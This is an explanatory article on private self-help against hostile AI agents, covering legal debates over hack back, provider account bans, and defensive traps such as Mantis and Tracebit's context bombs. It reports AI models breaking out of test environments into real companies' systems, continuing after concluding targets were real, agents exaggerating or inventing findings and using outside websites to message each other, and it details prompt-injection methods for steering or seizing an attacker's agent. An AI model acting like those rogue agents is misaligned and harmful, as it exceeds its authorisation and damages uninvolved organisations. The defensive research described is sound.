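# Private self-help against misbehaving AI agents

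## Misbehaving AI agents and the gap in public oversight

Private self-help against misbehaving AI agents is action that a firm or an individual takes to stop, undo or punish harm from an AI system without first going to court or to the police. It ranges from blocking a program from one's own website to breaking into the computer an attack comes from. Lawyers and security specialists argued about using such measures against human hackers long before AI. The argument extended to AI in 2026, when AI models broke into the systems of companies that had no connection to them and criminals began using AI to carry out intrusions in large numbers. Oversight lag is the time in which harm occurs but no public body has the rules, capacity or speed to respond. Much of the case for self-help depends on how long that lag is.

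An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or login credentials. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent looks at the result of each step and chooses the next one. Agents can edit files, fill in forms, enter commands and write code, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary of guidance from several governments' cybersecurity agencies. *Autonomous Hacking*, by the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), contrasts agents with ordinary software, which runs fixed instructions in a predictable order. An agent may pick a method that neither its developer nor its operator expected or authorised, so an operator can be held responsible for an act that no person decided on.

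### Malicious, rogue and unwelcome agents

A malicious agent does harm because a person directs it to. The AI company Anthropic detected an early large case in mid-September 2025 and described it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at its peak performing several operations per second. It also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results. All of this comes from one company's account of its own product, though the account is detailed. Anthropic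 reports that it ended the campaign itself, closing the accounts over ten days as it identified them. In the same period it notified victims and worked with the authorities.

A rogue agent does harm that its operator neither ordered nor wanted. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Two days later Anthropic began to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations across six of 141,006 test runs. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, they had a live connection.

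The models then behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and it continued after concluding in its written reasoning that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package into a public software registry, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company the model had not targeted, and the model used stolen credentials to go further into that company's infrastructure. A third, unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when evidence emerged that the target was real. The earliest of these intrusions dates to April. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything.

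Meta and Google also said that summer that their models had hacked real organisations from test environments, according to Johnson (2026) in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. Johnson adds that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of such escapes may have happened, though this is a guess about events that nobody recorded. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

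A "rogue" agent need not have plans of its own. In July, Anthropic saw no sign that any model had pursued a goal other than the one in its test, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. But in a follow-up assessment in September, after a fourth case had come to light, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It also gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to staff and transcripts for an independent investigation.

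An agent can also be merely unwelcome. A crawler, a program that collects web pages in bulk, may ignore the file that lists the pages a site wants left alone, since the file is only a request and doesn't block access. The dispute is harder when a customer authorizes a shopping agent that the shop doesn't want. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, entered Amazon customers' accounts with their own passwords and shopped for them. Amazon alleged that this continued after it had expressly withdrawn permission. A court granted a preliminary injunction, which was on hold pending appeal as of July 2026, according to Alston & Bird.

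Some conduct is borderline. Kobie (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* that OpenAI's agents used at least ten outside websites, many of them wikis, as message boards to communicate with one another during a test. The agents were rogue from OpenAI's point of view because they were breaking their test instructions, but for the site owners their conduct was closer to spam than to hacking.

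Whoever is behind a malicious agent wants the attack to continue, but the operator of a rogue agent will usually want to end it, so a telephone call to the operator may achieve more than a counter-attack. Anthropic, for example, halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. However, the victim may not know that anything is wrong, or whom to call.

### Agents that could outlast their operators

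Security researchers use the term highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA, for a system that can plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. To qualify, it must at least match the work of about ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to $1 million on one operation. It must also be able to keep itself running by setting up its own infrastructure, obtaining computing power and money, coordinating its copies and avoiding shutdown. None of the cases above meets this definition. The spies of 2025 had to approve each main step, and the models of 2026 were running in tests that their developers could stop.

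A HACCA may well have an operator, such as an intelligence service or a criminal gang, in which case it is an unusually powerful malicious agent. The legal position changes if the operator loses control and the agent sustains itself by paying for computing power with stolen funds or taking over other people's machines. Police can arrest a person and a court can order a company to stop, but nobody would be able to carry out an order to stop the agent. A developer that had let the agent loose might still owe damages, but awarding them would not shut down the agent's copies, which could be running in many countries on computers whose owners don't know they are there. This scenario is speculative. Early systems of this kind might run out of money before they did much damage, and researchers who take the danger seriously do not think a lasting escape is likely at that stage.

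### What public bodies had done by December 2026

The US government's most detailed response to the test intrusions is voluntary guidance from mid-October 2026. CISA, the federal civilian cybersecurity agency, issued it with the National Security Agency and a Commerce Department centre for AI standards. The agencies advised developers to tighten the technical controls around test environments, admit independent auditors and decide in advance when to shut a test down. They also warned against relying on AI models alone to supervise other AI models. According to Johnson, METR's president had told Congress earlier that month that developers do almost exactly this, because people cannot read all the data that tests produce. The agencies were therefore asking developers to change their normal practice, with no penalty for companies that decline.

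Regulators have so far used their compulsory powers to make inquiries. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Consumer protection law is an awkward fit for a break-in at a company that was never the developer's customer. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

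Three major AI proposals were before members of the US Congress in early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in the newsletter Transformer (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would do the most for victims of rogue agents, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Separately, a White House memorandum of 12 August lets vetted companies carry out approved cyber operations against foreign criminal groups.

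The authorities have mainly responded to malicious agents by issuing warnings. On 30 November CISA published *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert about attack tools in which a language model directs agents through the stages of an intrusion. CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It judges that the tools exploit the same weaknesses with the same techniques as before, but faster and against more targets at once. It therefore recommends the familiar measures of installing updates, limiting what is exposed to the internet and rehearsing the response. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) notes that Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts. On 1 December the FBI's director promoted Countershift,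 a six-step programme to help organisations prepare for intrusions and report them faster.

Practitioners disagreed about whether this was enough. One interviewed in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) welcomed the advisories but thought they came late. He wanted a fourth company to hear about an attack in time to act if the FBI had already seen it at three others. Another thought the government was doing its proper job, which he compared to a weather station's. Under either view, the organisation under attack still has to defend itself.

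### No rule, no capacity, too slow

Different forms of oversight lag call for different remedies. The intrusions during testing are the clearest case of a missing rule. No binding federal standard specified how US developers should seal a test environment, and Anthropic found its incidents through a voluntary search after a competitor's disclosure. The law is less clear in Europe, because some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. Legislation could close this gap, at least for developers subject to it.

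The wave of attacks in October 2026 points to a lack of capacity. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance firms. Most reported sharp rises in breaches, many of them between 30 and 100 per cent. The Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October alone as it had from January to June. But Sophos and Huntress saw no more incidents than a year earlier, and Rapid7 found that severe incidents had stayed level. The survey covers private responders, the people a victim would hire for self-help, so their lack of capacity weakens the idea that firms can simply step in for the state.

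Evidence on public capacity is more indirect. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that the Treasury, the Justice Department and the FBI were among the many US bodies that disclosed breaches that autumn. A breached agency can still investigate, but it has to repair its own systems at the same time.

Greig reports that Canadian officials dealt with incidents in which less than three hours passed between the choice of a target and privileged access to its cloud systems. Any authority would be too slow to intervene in such a case, since courts and police seldom act within three hours and would not yet have received a complaint. Anthropic needed ten days to map the 2025 espionage campaign, even though it was examining its own model's activity. More staff or a better statute would do little to shorten this kind of delay, which is the strongest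 reason for victims to prepare defences beforehand. However, a fast defence does not help a firm that has not noticed the intruder, and Anthropic's victims did not notice theirs from the spring until late July.

Existing US law does cover some misbehaviour by AI agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking, already forbids unauthorised access, and Alston & Bird expect courts to treat an agent that a person has told to hack as that person's tool. An executive order of June 2026 directed the Justice Department to give priority to such cases. Cases in which a capable agent was given vague instructions are harder to judge, and may depend on whether the break-in was foreseeable or whether the operator deliberately avoided finding out how the agent worked. Criminal liability is most doubtful when an agent is truly rogue, because the statute requires that a person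 acted knowingly or intentionally, and as of July no court had ruled on such a prosecution. But past warnings count as evidence, so after the summer of 2026 a developer will find it harder to call an escape unforeseeable.

Civil law reaches further. The same act lets victims with sufficient losses sue for damages and a court order to stop the conduct, and a new California law generally bars defendants from escaping liability solely because the AI acted autonomously. Amazon won its injunction against Perplexity under existing law, but as of July 2026 the appeal court had not decided whether the order would take effect.

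## Degrees of self-help, from blocking to striking back

A firm that finds a hostile AI agent in its systems can shut it out, warn other firms, or attack the machine it runs on. The harm these responses can do to other people varies greatly, depending on whose system they affect and what they do to it. The danger generally grows as a response moves from the defender's own machines to someone else's, and from monitoring a system to destroying it.

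### Self-help and its neighbours

Whether an act is self-help depends on where the authority for it comes from. A tester who breaks into a bank under a contract with that bank has the owner's permission, so the break-in isn't self-help. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, notes in an essay on hack back that a 2015 US statute lets a firm run defensive measures on another organisation's system with that organisation's written authorisation. But a client can hand over only the rights it has, so a victim cannot authorise a contractor to break into a third party's server. A company that seizes a criminal's websites under a court order isn't practising self-help either, because a judge approved the seizure beforehand.

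Self-defence covers only stopping an attack that is under way or about to begin. Self-help also covers undoing the damage afterwards and punishing whoever caused it. Whether an act is defence or punishment can depend on its timing. Jamming a server while it floods a bank's website is defence, but jamming it a week later is punishment. Vigilantism is organised force, or the threat of it, by private people against those they believe are breaking rules. A shop that bars an agent from its own website is not a vigilante, but a group of volunteers that hunts such agents across the internet and disables them might be.

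### From one's own network to a stranger's

*Into the Gray Zone* (2016), a report by a task force at George Washington University's Center for Cyber and Homeland Security, arranges eleven active-defence techniques against human hackers on a single scale of impact and risk. They fall between passive measures, such as firewalls, and outright offence. The table lists the steps available against an AI agent alongside that scale.

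| Response | Whose system it touches | What happens there | Place on the 2016 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The defender's | The agent loses access | Passive defence, below the scale |
| Sharing warnings | None directly | Recipients adjust their own defences | Lowest risk |
| Decoys | The defender's | The intruder gives itself away or loses time | Low risk |
| Tracing | The defender's, then perhaps machines along the route | Outside machines may give up information | Middle |
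| Switching off a hosted agent | The host's, with a customer's work on it | The agent stops | Not listed |
| Entering an outside system | A stranger's | The defender reads or retrieves data | Highest risk |
| Disabling or destroying an outside system | A stranger's | The machine stops or data disappears | Mostly offence, above the scale |

A campaign in 2026 shows several of the lower steps in use. Between 27 February and 2 March, an agent called hackerbot-claw, which introduced itself as an autonomous security researcher, targeted nine repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. They belonged to six organisations, including the software-monitoring company Datadog. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes how Datadog's own AI reviewer flagged the agent's first contribution within seconds. A second attempt 18 minutes later ran code, and the agent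 added a harmless change to a side branch. It got no further because Datadog had restricted what its automated routines could alter. Engineers fixed the weakness the same day. Every defensive step in Datadog's account took place in its own repositories.

Blocking of this kind rarely harms outsiders, except legitimate users whom the defender shuts out by mistake. But it only works if the defender can recognise the attacker, and AI makes that harder. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-linked espionage operation in which the attackers' agents monitored whether security products had detected their malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected.

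Warnings share one victim's knowledge with others. On 1 March, while hackerbot-claw was still active, Robinson's *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (2026) explained to open-source projects what the agent was looking for and how to close the gaps. A warning does not interfere with anyone's system, but it can prompt someone with more power than the sender to act. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the company began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp, and it passed further signals to other firms and the authorities. A mistaken warning passed on in this way could lead several firms to shut out the same innocent party.

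A decoy is a fake file, password or server that no legitimate user would touch, so any contact with it reveals an intruder. Related tools slow the intruder down or plant text meant to change what an AI model does. Tracing often begins with the defender's own records and can then extend to computers outside the defender's network. The 2016 task force therefore split beacons, small pieces of code hidden in files, into two kinds. One raises an alarm when someone tries to take the file out of the network. The other, riskier kind reports back from the outside computers that the stolen file passes through, which means the defender is collecting information from other people's machines.

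Google went further in 2009. After an intrusion linked to China, its security team followed the attackers to a command server in Taiwan and, by some accounts, entered it without authorisation. The team learned that the attackers had targeted at least 30 other companies, and Google shared its findings with them and with the US authorities. Nobody prosecuted Google. The task force thought this was partly because no identifiable victim of Google's response had come forward, so the case is weak evidence of how a less skilled company would fare.

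The most aggressive responses stop an outside machine from working. In 1999 Conxion, which hosted the World Trade Organization's servers, sent an incoming flood of traffic back to its source and overwhelmed the sending server. The FBI investigated in 2013 whether American banks had disabled servers in Iran that were attacking them, but brought no charges. The Carnegie Endowment (2017), a foreign-policy think tank, described a growing worldwide grey market for assertive private defence. Customers and sellers in such a market have good reason to keep quiet, so the few public cases probably understate how often firms go this far.

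### Where the 2016 order breaks down

The task force insisted that active defence and hack back are different, but common usage has not kept to that distinction. Broeders (2021), who reviewed proposals from Washington think tanks, observes that the American debate is often called by the more provocative name "hack back". In *Cyber Offense*, Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026) note that the term now includes tricks a victim plays inside its own network and even infiltrating criminal forums.

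The task force had trouble separating active defence from offence. It classed hacking back to retrieve or delete stolen data as offence, yet it also listed "rescue missions" to recover such data as the riskiest form of active defence. It distinguished the two by whether the defender intended to recover the data or to inflict damage, and advised against both. One of its co-chairs, Nuala O'Connor, dissented and wanted the line drawn at unauthorised access to another's computer. She argued that intention is hard to measure, particularly for the person whose computer someone is trying to enter. O'Connor's test is better for defining hack back, since the owner of an invaded server can establish that someone entered without permission but can only guess at the motive.

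Even a test based on access leaves some tools in dispute. A dye pack, for example, encrypts a file when a thief opens or removes it. Aspen Digital, which orders eight tactics from defence to offence, puts dye packs at the most defensive end because they affect only the victim's own data. The task force put them in the middle of its scale, and O'Connor regarded them as unauthorised access because the code runs on someone else's computer. The disagreement is over whether ownership of the data or of the computer matters more.

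AI agents make ownership even harder to establish. A single agent may use a model on the provider's servers, a control program on a rented cloud machine and an account in a third party's name. In one set of intrusions that Anthropic linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, the attackers stole access keys for AI services from a victim's software vendors. They used one of those keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone who traced those attacks to the key's account would have found that it belonged to another victim.

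Text can also reach an agent without anyone entering the computer it runs on. Hackerbot-claw posted messages on Datadog's public issue tracker to try to make the company's AI model follow the attacker's orders. The model recognised the attempt and ignored it, but a defender could similarly post instructions on its own website for an attacker's agent to read. Those instructions might change what happens on a stranger's computer, and it is not obvious how to classify such a response on the 2016 scale or under a test based on access.

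### AI providers as private enforcers

An agent built on a commercial model loses access to that model when the provider closes the account it runs on. Providers close accounts far more often than any victim is known to have hacked back. Anthropic reports banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second (Anthropic, 2026). It says it bans accounts for breaching its usage policy, its consumer or commercial terms, or its rules on which countries it serves, though it can warn or suspend a customer instead. Most of the banned accounts probably had nothing to do with hacking. Anthropic studied attackers' methods using 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026.

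Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists its steps as detecting suspicious activity, investigating it, attributing it where the evidence allows, and then banning the accounts involved. Attribution is optional because Anthropic can enforce its terms against an account without knowing who is behind it. The company's September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. Unlike the other six, distillation mainly harms the provider itself.

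OpenAI publishes its enforcement mostly as case studies. Between February 2024 and October 2025 it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gives the grounds for two bans in more detail. Both groups of accounts probably originated in China, where OpenAI does not offer its models, and both produced material for covert political campaigns. One group posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. The other criticised US tariffs, and OpenAI tied it to a network of probably fake X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

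In the tariff case OpenAI was therefore victim, investigator and judge at once. Most of the posts had drawn little or no response, and the company could not establish which institution the operators belonged to. These facts would be a poor basis for attacking somebody's computer but a more reasonable one for closing an account whose owner appears to have broken the terms of service.

These bans are self-help because the provider decides for itself that someone has done wrong and acts without a court. They stop short of hack back because the provider only withdraws its own service and leaves the customer's computers alone. A wrongly banned customer has agreed to the terms, and the provider can contact them and restore their access, whereas a mistaken hack back harms a stranger who agreed to nothing, and the damage may be permanent. A wrongful ban can still seriously harm a business that runs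 on the model, as well as that business's own customers if they depend on the agent.

A ban is also easy to escape. The 2025 report describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after earlier enforcement. OpenAI was also increasingly finding groups that used several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) makes the same point about a Chinese operator. An attacker who downloads a model and runs it on private hardware has no account for a provider to close, so a host or network operator would have to act.

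### What a wrongly banned customer can do

The usual remedy is an appeal to the company that imposed the ban. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3 per cent of the number of appeals. The proportion was similar in the first half of the year. The low rate could mean that the bans were nearly always right, or that reviewers tended to agree with their colleagues' first decision. The figures don't show which is true, and they leave out wrongly banned customers who never appealed.

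OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that a fault had led it to suspend accounts incorrectly, and it restored them. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), an outside log, dates the incident to 5 June and lists it as lasting under three hours. A user who had appealed at around that time complained of still being locked out (Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*). OpenAI's representative replied that this ban came a day before the fault and that a specialist team had reviewed it by hand. But the representative also confirmed that support staff could not reverse a final decision or start a second review. Whoever was right about this account, a customer whose appeal is wrongly rejected cannot appeal again within the company and can only sue, under terms the company wrote.

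Customers can't appeal a provider's action against them if they don't know about it. Providers can refuse single requests or give a customer a weaker service without closing the account. Anthropic promised in June 2026 to tell users when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns, but only after a backlash (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). In the European Union, the Digital Services Act adds some outside scrutiny by requiring Anthropic to report on enforcement and complaint handling for certain features of its chatbot.

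### Three hard cases

Suppose a cloud firm suspends a customer's agent because the agent is attacking a stranger. This is self-help even though the firm is not the victim, because the firm decides by itself that a wrong is under way and stops it. It is not hack back, because the firm acts on its own hardware. The Center for Cyber and Homeland Security suggested something similar, that hosting and cloud companies use their contractual access to defend their clients. In this case, however, the client is the source of the attack, and may be innocent if an intruder has taken over the account. Because of that uncertainty, suspending the agent is better than deleting it, since the firm can reverse a suspension and keep the evidence. GitHub removed hackerbot-claw's account, according to Briefly's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects*,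 but Hamsen and colleagues could still consult a log of everything the agent had done there.

A victim might instead find a password that the agent left behind, log in to the server that holds the stolen files and delete them. Attackers who use AI do make such mistakes. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's September report exposed the address of a rented server and the password to a relay. Using the password would still be hack back, because only the server's owner can permit entry, and the owner may be a cloud company or another victim. The victim's best argument is the common-law right to take back stolen property without violence, which some writers would extend to hack back, as Aspen Digital notes. The analogy is weak for data, because the thief has probably copied the files elsewhere and would still have them after the deletion. The 2016 task force called rescue missions "rarely successful"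 and advised against them even with government help.

The hardest case is a defender's agent that follows an intruder out of the network without being told to. Raghavan and colleagues imagine an agent that routinely probes its owner's systems, treats a machine under the attacker's control as one more system to examine, and continues into a third party's computers. They warn that the agent's autonomy would not shield the company from liability. A test based on intention gives no clear answer, since nobody at the company meant to rescue data or cause damage. Under O'Connor's test, the agent has plainly crossed the line. It has also become a rogue agent itself. To the third party it looks like any other intruder, and that firm now has to decide how to respond.

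## Traps and planted text that stop an intruding agent

When an AI agent opens a file or requests a web page, the result goes into its language model along with its operator's orders, and the model chooses the next step based on all of that text. Once an agent is inside a company's network, the company controls much of what it reads. Prompt injection means placing text where an AI model will read it, so that the model treats the text as an instruction or changes its behaviour. Attackers have long used it against other people's AI tools, and defenders now use it against attackers' agents.

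Planted text works because language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text, a weakness that *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) traces to how the models are built. In one benchmark the review covers, planted text succeeded against a GPT-4 agent in about a quarter of cases. Developers have since trained models to give more weight to their operator's instructions, which lowers the risk but does not remove it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that the problem may never be properly fixed, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks*.

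A one-in-four success rate would be poor for a defence, but a defender can improve it by choosing where the text sits and when the agent sees it. The text can also stop an agent that doesn't take it as an order. Many models refuse to deal with certain subjects, and the companies that host them often run separate checks that cut a conversation off, so a passage on a forbidden subject can end the agent's run.

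### Mantis, and where defence at home ends

The defensive use of planted text goes back to *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), which introduced a free tool called Mantis. Mantis adds fake services, such as a login page with an obvious flaw, to a real server. These look easier to break into than the real services, so an attacking agent tends to try them first. Mantis sends its planted text only after the agent has exploited a decoy. By then the agent has shown that it means harm, and the paper reports that an agent is easier to steer once it believes its attack is succeeding. A person looking at the same page would not see the text.

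In the passive mode, the text directs the agent into an endless fake file system. Each folder contains more folders with promising names, and the agent keeps searching them for a file that does not exist. A human intruder would soon see that the search was pointless, but no agent in the experiments turned back. The defender can also raise the attacker's bill by adding more fake folders, because providers of commercial models charge by the amount of text processed.

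In the active mode, the defender persuades the agent to run a program that gives the defender control of the computer the agent is working from. According to Pasquini and colleagues, the defender could then, for example, collect intelligence on the attacker, seize the machine or use it to get into the rest of the attacker's network.

They tested both modes in closed environments with three attack agents, which ran on OpenAI and Anthropic models of the time. The targets were three practice servers with simple flaws. Without Mantis, the agents broke in six to ten times out of ten, depending on the agent and the server. With Mantis, they succeeded in less than 3 per cent of runs, and Mantis achieved its aim in about 95 per cent. The easy targets made the test harder for Mantis, since each decoy had to compete with a real weakness that the agent could find quickly. But the models are two years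 old, so the result is weak evidence of how a current one would behave.

Mantis shows where defending one's own systems becomes hacking back. In the passive mode, the defender controls only their own server. The agent's operator loses time and money but can stop the agent at any moment. In the active mode, the defender takes control of someone else's computer without permission, which is hacking back. Tricking the agent into giving access is not the same as getting permission from the computer's owner. If the intruder is a rogue agent, the owner may be a company that never wanted the attack.

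The active mode was also slightly more reliable in the tests, because it needs the agent to make only one mistake, whereas the passive mode has to keep the agent occupied. A defender who cares only about results thus has a reason to choose the more aggressive option. But a careful attacker can run the agent on a sealed-off machine that holds nothing of value, and the defender then gains little by taking over the machine. Pasquini and colleagues present the passive mode as the more general defence for this reason and because hacking back raises legal and ethical problems.

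Some traps fall between the two modes. Pasquini and colleagues note that a defender could also make the agent waste computing power or network capacity on useless tasks. The defender still doesn't enter anyone else's system, but now decides what work someone else's machine does. The cost may also fall on someone other than the attacker. The attackers linked to ShinyHunters were using another victim's AI access key, so a trap that kept their agent working indefinitely would have run up that victim's bill.

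Later academic work also combines defence and counter-attack. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, describes a framework that hides valuable systems behind misleading information, detects AI intruders with decoys designed for language models and traps the intruders in loops.

### Context bombs

The best-known test on recent models comes from Tracebit, a company that sells decoys. Its *Context Bombs* (2026), published in July, describes short texts that the company hid in a decoy password to trigger an attacking agent's safety guardrails, the rules and filters that make a model refuse certain requests. Such a text can stop the agent before anyone reads the decoy's alert. Tracebit had found that decoys detect AI intruders well but leave little time to respond. In its earlier tests of ten models, the best ones took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and the decoys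 gave the defender about eight minutes' warning (Cox, 2026, *Context bombs*).

Tracebit built a copy of a company's Amazon cloud account, with about 300 resources and deliberate weaknesses that opened ten routes of attack. It gave each agent a login with few privileges and told it to explore the account and do as much as it could without destroying anything. In some runs the account had no decoys, and in others it had one decoy password containing a context bomb. Across 152 runs on five models, the agent gained administrator access in 57 per cent of runs without the decoy and 5 per cent with it. Full compromise, meaning administrator access plus a lasting way back in, fell from 36 to 1 per cent. The share of runs in which the agent completed at least one of the ten routes fell from 91 to 15 per cent.

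The published results by model do not all use the same measure, so the rows below are not a ranking.

| Model | Developer | Outcome measured | Without a context bomb | With one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Any route completed | 90% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Zhipu AI | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | DeepSeek | Any route completed | 100% | 13% |
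| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | Any route completed | 80% | 22% |

The subject of the text had to suit the model. Passages on dangerous biology stopped the two American models, while the Chinese models, which Tracebit reached through Chinese providers, responded to subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Tracebit mostly avoided texts about hacking, because an agent that reaches the decoy has already shown that it is willing to hack. It also discarded most of the texts it tried, because a passage that makes a model refuse on its own has much less effect in the middle of an attack, when the model has already read tens of thousands of words or word fragments.

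The drop is too large to be chance, but the exact percentages are less certain. If Tracebit divided the runs evenly, each model had about 15 runs in each condition. An agent that succeeded 15 per cent of the time would still fail all 15 runs about once in eleven tries, so Opus's zero does not prove that the attack had become impossible. Tracebit also added the decoy and the text at the same time. The text is the likelier cause of the drop, because the agents had not been told about decoys, but the July figures alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

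Tracebit had a commercial interest in the result and has since added context bombs to its product, but it publishes the texts, so others can check them. Anthropic's guardrails prevented the company from testing the Fable model in the simulated account, and Tracebit had not yet managed to test OpenAI's models reliably.

It is also unclear whether context bombs would have worked in the summer's best-documented intrusion. In *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026), the company concedes that it cannot tell, because it does not know which models or control programs were involved. It could list only the points where its ordinary decoys might have raised an alarm.

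### Making an attack slower and more expensive

By October Tracebit was using "context bomb" for a wider family of traps, most of which do not depend on a refusal. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* tested nine of these traps, separately and together, on seven models, with a two-hour limit per run. One leads the agent into decrypting useless material in stages, and another offers a very slow password-recovery service. A third is meant to persuade the agent to reveal its access and intentions. This time the baseline runs included ordinary decoys, so the comparison gives a better idea of what the traps themselves add.

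Townsend (2026) reports in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* that the traps cut attack success by up to 91 per cent and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive. This cost is the attacker's total spending on the model, including failed runs, divided by the number of objectives reached, so it can rise sharply even when some attacks still work. A higher cost matters much more to a criminal who attacks hundreds of firms for profit than to an intelligence service that wants one particular target.

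Even all nine traps together did not always stop an agent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly nine times as long when it faced all nine and completed fewer than half as many objectives per run, but it still completed some. GLM and Opus also reached objectives in some of those runs. In one case, GLM recognised that a decoy service was effectively endless.

One trap was a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. Some agents acted on it and stopped early, leaving real weaknesses untouched. Cox had noted in July that an agent does less damage when its instructions warn it of possible deception, but saw no way for defenders to use this, since the attacker writes those instructions. A fake report lets defenders give the same warning from inside their own network. But Astra reached its objectives sooner with the report in place, so a defender who had planted it against Astra might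 have had less time to respond.

Tracebit admits that in its experiments some agents recognised the simulated account as fake, and that some found access left behind by earlier agents. Its scoring program also missed some successful attacks. The company now tests each combination of model and trap ten times, each time in a fresh copy of the account. Ten runs are enough to reveal a large effect but not to distinguish a trap that works 80 per cent of the time from one that works 90 per cent.

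After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's speakers at the Black Hat security conference also advised defenders to use decoys to slow agents down, because an agent unsure whether a password is real has to move more cautiously. Cox adds that Hugging Face's staff had to piece together thousands of minor signals while the agent kept trying new routes. A single contact with a decoy is far easier to interpret.

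### Site owners against AI crawlers

Traps for intruders are still new, but website owners have used similar tools against AI crawlers since early 2025. These crawlers collect material to train or supply AI models, usually without breaking in, though some ignore owners' requests to leave their pages alone. A small site may have to pay for more traffic from crawlers than from human readers, or go offline under the load. Getting a regulator to act would take far longer than installing a free program.

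Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, introduced AI Labyrinth in March 2025. When it detects a crawler that ignores a site's rules on crawling, it can lead the crawler into a maze of AI-generated pages instead of blocking it. Blocking alerts the crawler's operator, who may send it back in disguise, whereas a crawler in the maze keeps loading useless pages. This makes the maze a tarpit, a trap that slows a visitor down without shutting it out. The pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the site, because Cloudflare did not want to spread false information. The maze also serves as a decoy. Its links are invisible to human readers, so a visitor that follows several of them is almost certainly a bot, and Cloudflare uses that evidence to recognise the same crawler on other sites.

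Nepenthes, which an anonymous developer released in January 2025, is cruder and more hostile. It slowly serves an endless series of pages that link only to one another. The site owner can also fill them with meaningless text in the hope of spoiling the data of anyone who trains a model on it. The developer calls the program malicious and warns that it does not distinguish AI crawlers from search engines, so a site that uses it carelessly may disappear from search results. Generating the pages also uses the site's own computing power.

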